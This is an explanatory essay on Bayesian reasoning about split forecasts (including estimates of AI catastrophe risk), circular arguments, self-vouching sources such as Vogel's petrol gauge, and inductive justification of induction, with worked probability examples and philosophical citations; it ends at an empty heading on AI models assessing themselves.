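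Judgements also change with how much detail a description contains. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes. The average answer was 58 percent. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73 percent. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32 to 53 percent when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. More than nine in ten American deaths are from natural causes, so separating the causes made the first estimate more accurate and the second less accurate.

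Listing the ways an event could happen can make it seem more likely, an effect psychologists call *unpacking*. It probably matters for forecasts in stages too. If an AI catastrophe requires six stages, it can fail to happen in six ways, and listing the stages may make it seem less likely. Listing six separate ways AI could cause a catastrophe would probably raise people's estimates instead, though neither list contains new evidence.

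### Ranges instead of single values

Carlsmith was very unsure of the probability he gave each stage, and his result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent when he tried low and high values. Some analysts of AI risk therefore give each stage a range of probabilities and look at the spread of the products. They point out that a single low probability makes the product low, so a high product needs high probabilities at almost every stage. On this view, the risk is more likely than not below the usual single figure.

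Suppose each of six stages has a chance of either 0.3 or 0.9, depending on facts nobody knows yet, and the two values are equally likely. The average at each stage is 0.6, and 0.6⁶ is 4.7 percent. In 42 of the 64 equally likely combinations, at least three stages have the low value and the product is 2 percent or less. In one, all six have the high value and the product is 53 percent.

The risk is probably 2 percent or less, but someone who doesn't know which of the 64 combinations is the real one should set her credence at their average, which is again 4.7 percent. When the stage values are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, however lopsided the spread is. Using the more typical 2 percent would neglect the few combinations that contribute most of the risk.

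The average does change if the stage values are related. If a single unknown fact makes all six values high or all six low, the average is half of 53 percent plus half of 0.07 percent, or about 27 percent. Each stage still averages 0.6, so multiplying those averages would underestimate the result by a factor of almost six. Carlsmith also tried sampling from ranges, which narrowed his results a little, but he noted that this missed some of the correlations between stages.

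Ranges are still useful for deciding what to investigate. If the first five stages all turned out to have the high value, the risk would be either 18 or 53 percent, depending on the sixth, so the sixth stage would be worth studying closely. The single figure of 4.7 percent does not show how much the risk can depend on one stage.

### When splitting a forecast helps

Splitting a forecast into stages helps most when the forecaster knows more about the stages than about the whole. A drug company forecasting whether a new medicine will succeed can use records of how often other medicines failed at each stage of testing. No such records exist for most of Carlsmith's stages, so his final probability depends on six guesses, and a direct guess at the total might be no worse. He gave the figures mainly so that people could say exactly where they disagreed, and the exchange with Soares served that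 purpose well.

There is little evidence on how splitting a question affects accuracy. In a comment quoted below Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, which scored volunteers' forecasts of world events, recalls that the project's top forecasters split questions like this all the time. This counts against Yudkowsky's advice never to use the method, though it is one person's recollection and those forecasters may have been good for other reasons.

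If one cause affects several stages, the forecaster can account for it first. In the candidate example, she can estimate his chances separately for a strong and a weak campaigner, then weight the two results by 0.2 and 0.8. This is much easier than working out how five successes should change his chance of passing the sixth stage. She should also add the probability of reaching the outcome by another route.

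The forecaster can then merge some stages and estimate again from scratch, preferably once she has forgotten her first figures, or ask someone who hasn't seen them to do it. If six stages give 2 percent and three give 12 percent, the number of stages is probably influencing her answer, and she shouldn't trust either figure much.

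## Why a circular argument cannot raise confidence

The stages of a forecast run in one direction, but some arguments return to where they started. In the letter example, the historian may date the letter from the paper and then learn that the expert dated the paper from the letter. In a passage that Atkinson and Peijnenburg quote, the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus argues that if a claim meant to confirm another needs that other claim to make it convincing, we cannot use either to establish the other, so we suspend judgement about both.

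Probability theory supports Sextus's complaint but leads to a slightly different recommendation. The historian should keep whatever credence she had before she reasoned in a circle, whether high or low.

### Two kinds of circular argument

An argument is circular if one of its premises is the conclusion itself, or if the reasoner believes a premise only because she believes the conclusion. "The letter dates from 1794, so the letter dates from 1794" is circular in the first way. People rarely repeat a claim so openly, but they may restate it in different words or many pages later. The historian's argument is circular in the second way. Her premise that the mill made the paper in 1794 differs from her conclusion, and a colleague who had seen the mill's ledger could use the same argument without circularity.

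A circular argument can be valid. In "C, therefore C", the premise can't be true while the conclusion is false. *Circular Arguments Analysis* (2006) points out that this argument is therefore not a fallacy under a standard definition, which says a fallacy is an argument that seems valid but isn't. The fault must lie in how the argument can affect someone's beliefs.

Circularity is hard to define in a way that covers the bad arguments and spares the good ones. Sgaravatti (2013) explains in *Petitio Principii* that checking whether the conclusion is among the premises is not enough. A circular argument for any conclusion C could pass that test if someone picked an unrelated claim Q and argued "C or Q; C or not Q; therefore C". Neither premise is C, but together they are equivalent to it. If we instead called an argument circular whenever its premises could not be true without its conclusion,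 every valid argument would be circular.

Under a third definition, an argument is circular if nobody could have good grounds for the premises without having good grounds for the conclusion. This definition is also too broad. Someone with good grounds for the axioms of arithmetic arguably has good grounds for everything that follows from them, including Fermat's Last Theorem, even if she could never follow the proof.

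Sgaravatti's solution is to consider the beliefs a person holds for good reasons, rather than the grounds available to her. On his definition, an argument is circular for someone if, given her evidence, she must justifiably believe the conclusion in order to justifiably believe the premises. A student can justifiably believe the axioms before she believes the theorem, so the proof is not circular for her. The argument from the paper to the letter is circular for the historian but not for the colleague who has seen the ledger. "C, therefore C" is circular for everyone, whatever their evidence.

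The definition also covers arguments that are less obviously circular. In one of Sgaravatti's examples, someone sees Jones kick a ball between two white posts and infers that Jones has scored a goal, and therefore that a football match is taking place. But the kick is a goal only if this is a match, rather than, say, a rehearsal for a film about football. Suppose the observer's credence that it was a match was 0.9 before the kick, and actors rehearsing a goal kick the ball between the posts five times as often as players in a match. Seeing the kick should then lower her credence to 0.64. As in the example of the zebra and the disguised mule, the observation is evidence against the conclusion it seems to establish.

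### The proof

Let C be the conclusion and R the premise, and suppose that a person's only source of information about R is what she thinks about C. She uses the chain formula to work out her credence in R from her credence in C, then uses it again to argue back from R to C:

P(C) = P(C | R) × P(R) + P(C | not R) × P(not R).

By the definition of conditional probability, the first product on the right is P(C and R) and the second is P(C and not R). These two cases don't overlap and together cover every case in which C is true, so the two products add up to the P(C) she started with.

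Suppose the historian starts with a credence of 0.5 that the letter dates from 1794. She thinks the paper has a 0.9 probability of being from 1794 if the letter is, and 0.3 if it isn't. Her credence that the paper is from 1794 is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the letter is from 1794 is 0.45/0.6 = 0.75 if the paper is, and 0.05/0.4 = 0.125 if it isn't. When she uses these values to recalculate her credence in the letter's date, she gets 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as when she started.

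A circle made entirely of valid steps has the same limitation. If A entails B, then B is at least as probable as A. If B also entails C and C entails A, none of the three can be less probable than another, so all three are equally probable. Mathematicians often use this method to prove that several statements are equivalent, and such a proof can be a discovery. It shows that the statements are either all true or all false, but not which.

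### Runaway updating

Circular arguments seem to work when the reasoner treats the premise as something she has just learned. In the example, paper from 1794 has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3, in favour of the letter being from that year. The historian infers that the paper is probably from 1794, so she multiplies her odds by 3 and raises her credence from 0.5 to 0.75. She is now more confident about the letter's date, which makes her more confident about the paper's date, so she multiplies by 3 again. Her credence rises to 0.9, and after a third round to 0.96.

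Nobody has examined the paper during these three rounds. The method would also have raised any other starting credence between 0 and 100 percent. A reader who thought it only 1 percent likely that the letter was from 1794 would be more than 99 percent sure after ten rounds. If the historian had begun by guessing 1795, the same steps would have raised confidence in that date instead.

She makes two mistakes. The likelihood ratio of 3 applies only if she learns that the paper is from 1794, but she has only calculated a credence of 0.6 from her opinion of the letter. *Foundationalism, Probability, and Mutual Support* (McGrew and McGrew, 2008) distinguishes such a calculation from support. One claim's probability can help us calculate another's without the first claim being evidence for the second.

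Even if the historian did learn the paper's date, she could use the likelihood ratio only once. McGrew and McGrew note that updating on the same claim twice is impossible. Once she has learned that the paper is from 1794, that claim has probability 1 whether or not the letter is from that year. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a second update changes nothing.

Both mistakes are easy to miss in the expert's report, because it comes from another person and looks like new information. Its likelihood ratio depends on how he reached his date. If he copied whatever year people already gave the letter, he would have reported 1794 whether or not that year was right, so his report has a ratio of 1. If he also compared the watermark with dated sheets, his report supports the date, but only as strongly as that comparison does.

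### Loops of conditional probabilities

One mathematical result seems to contradict the proof. Let A and B be two claims with no evidence for either. If B is true, A has a probability of 0.9, and if B is false, 0.2. The same numbers hold in the other direction, for B given A and given not A. The chain formula then gives two equations:

P(A) = 0.2 + 0.7 × P(B), and P(B) = 0.2 + 0.7 × P(A).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives P(A) = 0.34 + 0.49 × P(A), so P(A) = 0.34/0.51, or 2/3. P(B) is also 2/3. Two claims that depend only on each other seem to have made each other fairly probable.

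The essay *Conditionals All The Way Down* uses successive bounds to explain how conditional probabilities alone can determine an unconditional probability in an endless chain, and the same method works here. P(B) must be between 0 and 1, so P(A) must be between 0.2 and 0.9. Each further step narrows the range, which converges on 2/3.

Where does the 2/3 come from? Imagine that someone has read 300 letters and noted whether each has feature A and feature B.

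| | B | not B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| not A | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 300 |

Of the 200 letters with B, 180 have A, so the probability of A given B is 0.9. Of the 100 without B, 20 have A, so the probability of A without B is 0.2. Both probabilities are the same with A and B exchanged. Anyone who worked out these four conditional probabilities from the table could already see that 200 of the 300 letters have A. The loop only recovers that figure from the conditional probabilities.

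The historian's circle works in the same way. Her four conditional probabilities were 0.9 and 0.3 for the paper, and 0.75 and 0.125 for the letter. Together they fix the letter's probability at 0.5, because she used her starting credence of 0.5 to work out the second pair. If she wrongly raised her credence to 0.75 but kept all four numbers, repeatedly going round the loop would bring it down to 0.59, then 0.54, and eventually back to about 0.5.

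It follows that nobody can choose the four numbers freely. The odds of A when B is true, divided by the odds of A when B is false, must equal the same ratio for B given A. Both of these *odds ratios* are equal to

P(A and B) × P(not A and not B) / [P(A and not B) × P(not A and B)],

which stays the same if A and B change places. In the example, the odds of A are 9 to 1 if B is true and 1 to 4 if it is false, so both odds ratios are 36.

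Suppose someone keeps the probability of A at 0.9 if B is true and 0.2 if B is false, but sets the probability of B at 0.8 if A is true and 0.3 if A is false. The odds ratios are now 36 and about 9.3. The two equations still have a solution, with A at about 0.63 and B at about 0.62. But the probability that both are true is 0.55 when calculated from B and 0.50 when calculated from A. Her numbers contradict each other, so she should not trust the solution.

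In *Justification by Infinite Loops* (2010), Atkinson and Peijnenburg prove that a claim can have a well-defined probability even if its justification forms a closed loop. The probability is always well defined as the loop grows towards infinite size, whereas some infinite straight chains don't determine one. They take this to suggest that infinite justification fits better with *coherentism*, the view that beliefs are justified by how they fit together, than with the view that justification runs in a line. In *Loops and Networks* (2017), they add that infinite loops and infinite chains usually give a claim the same probability. The two differ only when the chain is exceptional, meaning that the influence of distant claims never fades.

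Critics of Atkinson and Peijnenburg accept the mathematics but doubt that it shows how anyone's belief is justified. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* examines the grounds for the beliefs in their examples of endless chains and finds no reason to think the chains justify those beliefs. Podlaskowski and Smith (2014) also urge care about what such results show in *Probabilistic regresses and the availability problem for infinitism*.

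The table of letters supports the critics. A person is justified in believing that a letter probably has feature A if someone counted the letters properly. She would be equally justified if she looked up the total and never thought about the loop. A coherentist can reply that the count rests on other beliefs, such as the belief that the reader recognised the features correctly, but those beliefs would still lie outside the loop between A and B.

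### Support from outside the loop

Two beliefs can support each other without circularity if each has evidence of its own. McGrew and McGrew discuss a crossword in which 4 across may be "ruby" and 2 down may be "irate", which share the letter R. Each word is suggested by its own clue and makes the other word more likely. The solver can properly become surer of both, because each word passes on support from a different clue. If she had no clue for 2 down and chose "irate" only because it fitted the R, that word would give her no further reason to write "ruby".

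The historian would be in the solver's position if she had one piece of outside evidence about the paper and another about the letter. Suppose a ledger supports dating the paper to 1794 with a likelihood ratio of 4, a biography supports the same date for the letter with the same ratio, and neither source used the other. With the conditional probabilities from before, her credences should be as follows.

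| Outside evidence | Credence in the paper's date | Credence in the letter's date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ledger only | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Biography only | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The ledger raises her credence in the letter's date from 0.80 to 0.89, and the biography raises her credence in the paper's date from 0.86 to 0.93. Thinking about the paper and the letter again would not raise either figure further.

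McGrew and McGrew conclude that a ban on loops should apply within a single line of evidence. One line may run from the ledger through the paper to the letter, and another from the biography through the letter to the paper, but no line may include the same claim twice.

They also consider whether a single piece of evidence E could require a loop by affecting B only through C and C only through B. They call this a *tangle* and prove that it is impossible unless B and C are in effect a single question. Suppose that learning E multiplies the probability of B by some number k other than 1. Because E affects C only through B, the share of B cases where C is also true stays the same, so E also multiplies the probability of "B and C" by k. Because E affects B only through C, the share of C cases where B is also true stays the same, so E must multiply the probability of C by k too. By the same reasoning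 with "B and not C", E multiplies the probability of "not C" by k. But the probabilities of C and "not C" must add up to 1 both before and after learning E, which is possible only if k is 1.

The proof fails if "B and C" or "B and not C" has a probability of zero, since there is then nothing to multiply. This happens, for example, when two people own one lottery ticket together. Evidence that one of them has won is also evidence that the other has, and neither claim has to support the other.

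A circle may be hard to see in a long argument, but a simple procedure will find it. We draw the argument as a graph and mark every claim that has grounds outside the argument, such as an observation or a document. We then mark any claim that has a complete set of marked reasons, and repeat this step until no more claims qualify. Any claim still unmarked has no support that traces back to anything outside the argument.

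In the circular version of the letter argument, the historian can mark the writer's habit of using paper in the year it was made, because she knows of it from his other letters. But she can mark the letter's date only after the paper's, and the paper's only after the letter's, so she can mark neither. If she finds the ledger, she can mark the paper's date and then the letter's.

Doyle (1978), in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, made a rule of this kind part of a computer program. His *truth maintenance system* records a problem-solving program's justifications for its claims. The system accepts a claim only if it has a non-circular proof from basic hypotheses, which Doyle calls "well-founded support". When the program supplies a new justification, the system checks whether a previously unsupported claim now has well-founded support, then looks for other claims it can accept as a result.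 Doyle labels claims "in" or "out" instead of true or false. An "out" claim lacks a valid justification but may still be true.

A cruder program might keep a claim as long as it still kept one of the reasons for it. If the historian discovered that the ledger was a forgery, such a program would keep both dates, because each would still support the other. A program that starts again from the outside evidence would drop both.

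Doyle's system treats support as all or nothing, so it can find a circle but can't measure how strong the outside support is. In the table above, the ledger alone is enough for the letter's date to pass the test, yet the historian's credence in that date should be only 0.66.

### When an apparent circle has some force

Textbooks often illustrate circular reasoning, or *begging the question*, with the argument that God exists because the Bible says so, and the Bible is the word of God. In *Circular arguments, begging the question and the formalization of argument strength*, Hahn, Oaksford and Corner (2005) use Bayes' rule to work out when circular reasoning is good or bad. In *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) observe that circular arguments have the same structure as some widely accepted arguments. They therefore suggest that the problem with the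 bad examples is their content, not their form.

This fits how Assaad and colleagues explain the traditional fallacies in general. Some examples of a fallacy are much weaker than others, and a likelihood ratio can reflect this because it depends on what the argument is about.

An argument that looks circular can have some force if it also draws on outside evidence. A smudged word in the historian's letter is either "bridge" or "ridge", and the town's bridge opened in 1794. The historian says that the word must be "bridge" because the letter is from 1794, when people were writing about the bridge, and that the letter must be from 1794 because it mentions the bridge. The smudged word is outside evidence because it can only be read as "bridge" or "ridge", whatever the letter's date.

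Suppose an unclear word in a letter is either "bridge" or "ridge". The probability that it is "bridge" is 0.6 if the letter is from 1794 and 0.2 if it is from another year. The marks on the page have probability 0.7 if the word is "bridge" and 0.3 if it is "ridge". The probability of the marks is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 if the letter is from 1794, and 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, which raises a credence of 0.5 in the 1794 date to 0.59.

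 The 70 and 30 percent measure only how well the smudge fits each word, whatever the year.

If the historian first decided that the word was "bridge" and then treated it as clearly legible, she would apply a ratio of 0.6/0.2, or 3, and reach 0.75. The increase from 0.59 to 0.75 comes entirely from using the supposed date to read the word and then using the word to support the date. If the smudge fitted both words equally well, the correct ratio would be 1, and the same form of argument would give no support to the date.

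An argument can also help someone who has neglected her own evidence. *On Reasonable Question-Begging Arguments* (2002) criticises Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's proposal that a question-begging argument can be reasonable when, among other conditions, the listener has independent reasons to accept the premises but isn't using them. The historian might have read the ledger years ago and forgotten it until a colleague's argument brought it to mind. On Sgaravatti's definition, the argument would not be circular for her, because her evidence lets her believe the premise without first believing the conclusion.

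The proof that a circular argument returns the starting credence also assumes that the reasoner's credences are consistent. People are often unsure whether their beliefs are consistent, and working through a circular argument may expose a contradiction. If a false theory has a 20 percent chance of failing this consistency test and a true one never fails it, passing has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and raises a credence of 0.5 to about 0.56. This is the same kind of evidence as a colleague's approval of a proof, and repeating the test adds nothing. Hearing someone else defend a claim with only a circular argument can count slightly against it, since a person with a better argument would probably have used it.

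### How people judge circular arguments

*Structure and pragmatics in informal argument* (Brem, 2003) discusses experiments by Rips (2002) on whether people recognise circular arguments. Rips separated three features: whether an argument repeats an earlier claim, whether the repetition occurs in the same line of justification, and whether the claim rests on information that both sides accept. People's judgements of circularity depended heavily on the first two and very little on the third.

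They were therefore responding mainly to the shape of the argument. Shape is a useful warning, but the third feature determines whether the repeated claim has outside support. A person who relies on shape alone could wrongly reject the crossword solver's reasoning, or miss a circle in which the repeated claim is never stated, as when the expert doesn't mention how he dated the paper.

Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, ran experiments on how strong people find circular arguments and two other traditional fallacies. They treat all three as forms of argument whose strength depends on their content.

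Even young children can tell some circular arguments from better ones. The Psychologist reports an experiment in which children aged three to five, and adults, chose between a circular argument and one based on what someone had perceived. The researchers concluded that children have basic skills in evaluating arguments from at least the age of three. Older children chose more consistently, though not always better. A minority of the four- and five-year-olds and of the adults favoured the circular argument every time, while none of the three-year-olds did. One possible reason is that listeners may take a person's confidence in repeating a claim as a sign that she knows it is true. Her testimony would then be evidence, but stating the claim once would have provided the same evidence.

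## Sources and rules that vouch for themselves

The historian trusts the expert who dates her paper partly because she believes he has always been right. Suppose she then realises that nobody ever checked his dates, and that she counted each one as right only because he gave it. His perfect record is then no evidence that he is reliable. Philosophers use the term *bootstrapping* for concluding that a source is reliable from that source's own reports.

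### The petrol gauge

The standard example comes from Jonathan Vogel, who introduced it in 2000. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, describes a driver, Roxanne, whose petrol gauge works. She has no evidence that it works and no other way to find out how much petrol she has. Each day she reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. So the tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right today.

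On other days the gauge reads "half" or "a quarter", but she always reaches the third line. After ten days she concludes that the gauge has a perfect record and must be reliable.

A perfect record would be excellent evidence that the gauge works, if Roxanne had one. Barnett supposes that the gauge has five possible readings, so if it gave them at random, it would be right ten times in a row only about once in 10 million tries. Someone who measured the petrol with a dipstick every day and found ten matches could be almost certain that the gauge worked. But the dipstick could have shown that the gauge was wrong, whereas Roxanne would have counted ten successes whatever the gauge had read.

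She has observed only ten gauge readings. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, adds that her brother might drive the car or put in petrol before she looks each day, so even the pattern of readings is no evidence of whether the gauge is reliable. A random gauge would then be as likely to produce those readings as a reliable one, so their likelihood ratio is 1.

Suppose Roxanne starts with a credence of 0.5 that the gauge is always right and 0.5 that it is random, and considers all five petrol levels equally likely. Her credence that today's reading is right should be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Barnett calls this average the source's *expected reliability*. He argues that when she has no other evidence about the petrol level, this should also be her credence in what the gauge shows.

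Her credence that all ten readings are right should be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2¹⁰, which is barely above 0.5. After ten days of readings, she should therefore be as unsure about the gauge as she was at the start. She went wrong on the first day, when she treated a claim with a credence of 0.6 as a fact.

### Cohen's dilemma

People may be in Roxanne's position with their own senses. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, imagines testing his colour vision by looking at coloured cards. The first card looks red, so he concludes that it is red, and therefore that his colour vision worked. He does the same with the other cards and infers that his colour vision is reliable, which is absurd.

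To avoid this, he could require a reason to trust his eyes before he believes anything they show him. But whether human eyesight is reliable is a question about the world, and it is hard to see how anyone could answer it without looking. If people must justify their trust in perception before they can justify any belief based on it, and must justify some of those beliefs before they can justify that trust, then no such belief is ever justified. A theory of knowledge must therefore give up one of these requirements. If it gives up the first, it seems to let people learn far too easily that their senses are reliable. Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge in a 2002 paper.

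James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism, so we may have to accept some bootstrapping. Cohen rejects this because he knows before he tests his eyes that he will score them as perfectly accurate, and a test with a known result can't confirm anything.

Vogel proposed that a rule for forming beliefs cannot justify the belief that the rule itself is reliable. Cohen objects with a case in which an oracle tells him that his colour vision is reliable if it ever works ten times in a row. If he is justified in believing that it has worked ten times in a row, its reliability follows by simple logic from two justified beliefs, yet Vogel's ban would stop him from believing it. Limiting the ban to inductive steps would allow the reasoning in the oracle case, which is just as absurd.

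Jonathan Weisberg suggested a different ban. If a person's original evidence doesn't support a conclusion by itself, she can't reach that conclusion through an intermediate claim that she inferred from the evidence. Cohen replies that, under this ban, a person could know that a card looks red and is red, but not that its apparent colour matches its real one. Douven and Kelp also consider the ban too broad, and argue in *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) that fairly modest restrictions on this type of reasoning are enough.

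Cohen's own answer is that every step of the reasoning is correct but he learns nothing new from it. Before he looks at a card, he can suppose that it looks red and infer from this that it is red. He is therefore already justified in believing that if the card looks red, it is red, and the same goes for every other colour. By looking, he learns only which colour it is. The drawback is that he has some justification for trusting his eyes before he has ever used them, even though whether eyes are reliable is a fact about the world. Cohen admits that this has an air of "pulling the rabbit out of the hat".

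Bayes' rule agrees with him that the test adds nothing, but it does not explain where the initial trust comes from.

### When a claim to be reliable is evidence

A source may also claim to be reliable. If an unreliable source would be just as likely to make that claim as a reliable one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the claim is no evidence of reliability. Titelbaum illustrates this with a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester, Giacomo, is really a ladies' man. The king orders him to tell true stories of his conquests if he is, and to invent convincing ones if he isn't. The king will hear stories of conquests either way, so he learns nothing from them, even if every one is true. Titelbaum calls an inquiry "no-lose" if it could support a claim but could never count against it, and argues that a correct theory of justification would not allow such inquiries.

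But some unreliable sources would not claim to be reliable. Barnett describes an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. A visitor asks a man whether he is a knight. Suppose he is not a knave and is equally likely to be a knight or a fool. A knight would certainly say "yes", and a fool would say it with probability 0.5, so a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the credence that he is a knight from 1/2 to 2/3.

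An islander's claim that he is a knight is weaker evidence than his word about somebody else. Suppose he and another islander are each equally likely to be a knight or a fool. If he says that the other is a knight, the visitor's credence that the other is a knight should be 3/4. A fool can mistake a knight for a fool or a fool for a knight, but when he is wrong about himself, he always says that he is a knight.

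The visitor can learn more by asking again, because a fool who answers at random each time will probably contradict himself. After three answers of "yes", the likelihood ratio is 8 and the credence that the man is a knight is 8/9. But asking again can't distinguish a knight from a knave, who also says "yes" every time. The table shows what happens if the man is equally likely to be a knight, a knave or a fool.

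| | Chance of "yes" each time | Credence after one "yes" | Credence after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 1 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Knave | 1 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Fool | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The visitor becomes nearly certain that the man isn't a fool, but has no more reason than before to believe what he says about the weather.

Roxanne could use the same method by reading her gauge twice within a minute. If random readings were the only possible fault, a match would raise her credence in the gauge from 0.5 to 0.83, because a random gauge gives the same reading twice only one time in five. But a gauge that is stuck, or always reads a quarter too high, would pass this test too. Cohen makes a similar point about his colour vision. If things seemed to keep changing colour, he would have reason to doubt his eyes, so it is slightly reassuring that they don't. But the colours he sees would be just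 as stable if red things always looked green to him.

The same question arises about reason itself. Reid thought that using reasoning to prove that reasoning is trustworthy is as ridiculous as asking a man whose honesty is in doubt whether he is honest. Keith DeRose replied in 1992, in defence of Descartes, that a faculty can turn out to be unreliable when people use it to examine itself, so it is some evidence of reliability if this doesn't happen. Barnett accepts that such a result can be evidence against the hypothesis that a faculty is merely unreliable. But Descartes also worried that a demon had designed his mind to go wrong, and such a mind, like a knave, might well conclude that it was reliable.

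### Moore's proof of an external world

The philosopher G. E. Moore offered a proof that things exist outside the mind. In the short version that philosophers now discuss, he holds up a hand and argues that here is a hand, that a hand is a material thing, and that there is therefore at least one material thing. The argument is valid and most people believe its premises, but hardly anyone thinks it would help someone wondering whether the material world is real.

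Wright (2007) explains this in *The Perils of Dogmatism* with the example of seeing a hand. The experience supports the claim that there is a hand only for someone who already has information that there is a material world and that the senses are a fair guide to it. If she instead had reason to believe that she was a handless brain in a vat and that a computer controlled all her experiences, the same experience would support the claim that the computer was now producing the illusion of a hand. If Wright is correct, Moore's proof is circular in Sgaravatti's sense, because a person must be justified in believing the conclusion before she can be justified in believing the premise.

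Jim Pryor denies this. On his view, called *dogmatism*, seeing a hand directly justifies a person in believing there is a hand, unless she has some reason for doubt. She doesn't first need evidence that her senses are reliable or that she isn't in a vat. Moore's premise could then justify his conclusion. The proof would still fail to convince a sceptic, because someone who doubts her senses can't rely on what she sees until she has dealt with that doubt.

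White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, raises an objection from probability theory. Let F be the claim that the thing in front of her is a perfect fake, which isn't a hand but looks exactly like one, and let E be the claim that it looks like a hand. Since a perfect fake is certain to look like a hand, P(E | F) is 1, and Bayes' rule gives

P(F | E) = P(F) × P(E | F) / P(E) = P(F) / P(E).

P(E) can't be greater than 1, so the probability of a perfect fake after looking is at least as high as it was before. Looking therefore can't make her more confident that the thing is not a perfect fake, just as looking at the zebra couldn't make the observer more confident that it was not a disguised mule. Since a real hand isn't a fake, her confidence that it is a hand can't exceed her confidence that it is not a fake. If she ends up 95 percent sure that it is a hand, she must have been at least 95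 percent sure, before she looked, that she would not be looking at a perfect fake.

The calculation also applies when the whole material world might be an illusion. No experience can count against the hypothesis that there are no material things and something else is producing exactly that experience. White concludes that an experience justifies a belief only if the person has independent justification for rejecting such hypotheses.

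*In Defence of Dogmatism* replies that White confuses an experience with the belief that one is having it. White's calculation shows what follows when a person learns E, the claim "this looks like a hand to me", whereas Pryor says the experience itself justifies her belief that there is a hand. This distinction may save the view that seeing a hand is enough to justify believing it is there. It helps Moore less, because someone who notices how things look to her does learn E, and E is no evidence against a perfect illusion.

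White's argument leads to scepticism only if people also have no prior reason to reject such illusions. Cohen counts Wright and White among the philosophers who think that people have a non-perceptual reason to trust perception. They disagree with Pryor about whether this trust needs its own justification, but nobody in the dispute thinks that Moore could get that justification by looking at his hand.

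### Defending induction by induction

*Induction* here means inferring that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. Hume asked what justifies it. The natural answer, that it has usually worked, relies on induction to conclude that it will keep working.

Evans and Thébault (2020), in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, describe a reply that Van Cleve and others have developed. An argument such as "C, therefore C" is *premise circular*, whereas one that defends a rule of inference by using that rule is *rule circular*. The defence of induction has only one premise, that induction has worked in the past, which even a sceptic can accept. It is circular because it uses induction to get from that premise to a conclusion about the future. Evans and Thébault say that such an argument isn't vicious as long as using the rule doesn't guarantee that the argument will support it.

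By this standard, the inductive defence is better than Roxanne's. She assumed that every reading was right, whereas people can check inductive predictions against what happens. If most of them had failed, people would have had an inductive reason to stop trusting induction.

A standard objection is that people could defend *counter-induction* in the same way. A counter-inductor expects whatever has happened often to stop happening. His predictions nearly always fail, and when asked why he continues, he answers that a method that has failed so often is due for a success. His argument is also rule circular, and it doesn't guarantee a favourable verdict either, because a run of successes would have led him to expect failure. So Evans and Thébault's condition can't distinguish induction from counter-induction.

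Van Cleve replied in 1984 that the arguments differ because of how the world is, not because of their form. An inductive argument can justify its conclusion if induction is in fact reliable, whether or not anyone has shown this beforehand. If induction is reliable, counter-induction is not, so the counter-inductor's argument justifies nothing. This explains how one argument could be good and the other bad, but it doesn't help anyone find out which is which. Roxanne's gauge is also a familiar problem for this reply. The gauge is in fact reliable, so the same reasoning seems to justify her beliefs about the petrol and then her belief that the gauge is reliable. Vogel designed the example as an objection to this type of theory, and Van Cleve's later argument about scepticism is a reason to tolerate the result.

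Evans and Thébault are more interested in doubts about particular kinds of induction. Someone who accepts that the future resembles the past may still wonder whether distant places resemble nearby ones. She can note that when people became able to observe distant things, those things regularly resembled nearby ones, and infer that this will continue. This argument uses one form of induction to support another, and can convince anyone who doesn't reject induction altogether. Evans and Thébault call this *inductive triangulation*, and accept that it does not answer the complete sceptic.

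### Examining one's methods with those methods

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky starts from the same problem and admits that Bayes' rule alone doesn't solve it. In his example, someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If she initially assumed that every proportion of red balls was equally likely, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11. If she initially assumed that the urn held ten red and ten white balls, it is 7/11. The same draws make red less likely under the first assumption and more likely under the second, so she can't use the evidence to decide how to learn from it.

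He concludes that people should examine their methods of reasoning with the best methods they have, including the ones under examination, because they have nothing else to use. No argument could persuade a listener who started with no rules of inference. He distinguishes this approach from treating some assumption as beyond question, because a person who uses her mind to examine her mind may find and correct faults, then look again with the improved methods.

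Yudkowsky argues that this does not permit every circular belief. He imagines a sheet of paper with two sentences, one saying that everything on the sheet is true and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Believing the sheet would be consistent, but there is no plausible account of how writing those words could have made them match the real mass. There is such an account for human reasoning, because natural selection would have removed creatures that learned from experience as badly as the counter-inductors. He adds that the Bible's claim to be the word of God would deserve more attention if the book had also contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry. That would be outside evidence, like Roxanne's dipstick reading.

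Readers of the essay objected that examining one's beliefs using other beliefs can only show that they are consistent, and that the principle of questioning everything seems exempt from questioning. Yudkowsky anticipated the first objection. He concedes that most randomly generated minds would be wrong even after becoming consistent, but answers that evolution did not generate human minds at random. People know about evolution through induction, however, so this answer will reassure only those who already trust induction. His advice is more useful for helping such people find their mistakes than for answering Hume, and it works only when the examination could count against the beliefs being examined.

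### AI models that assess themselves

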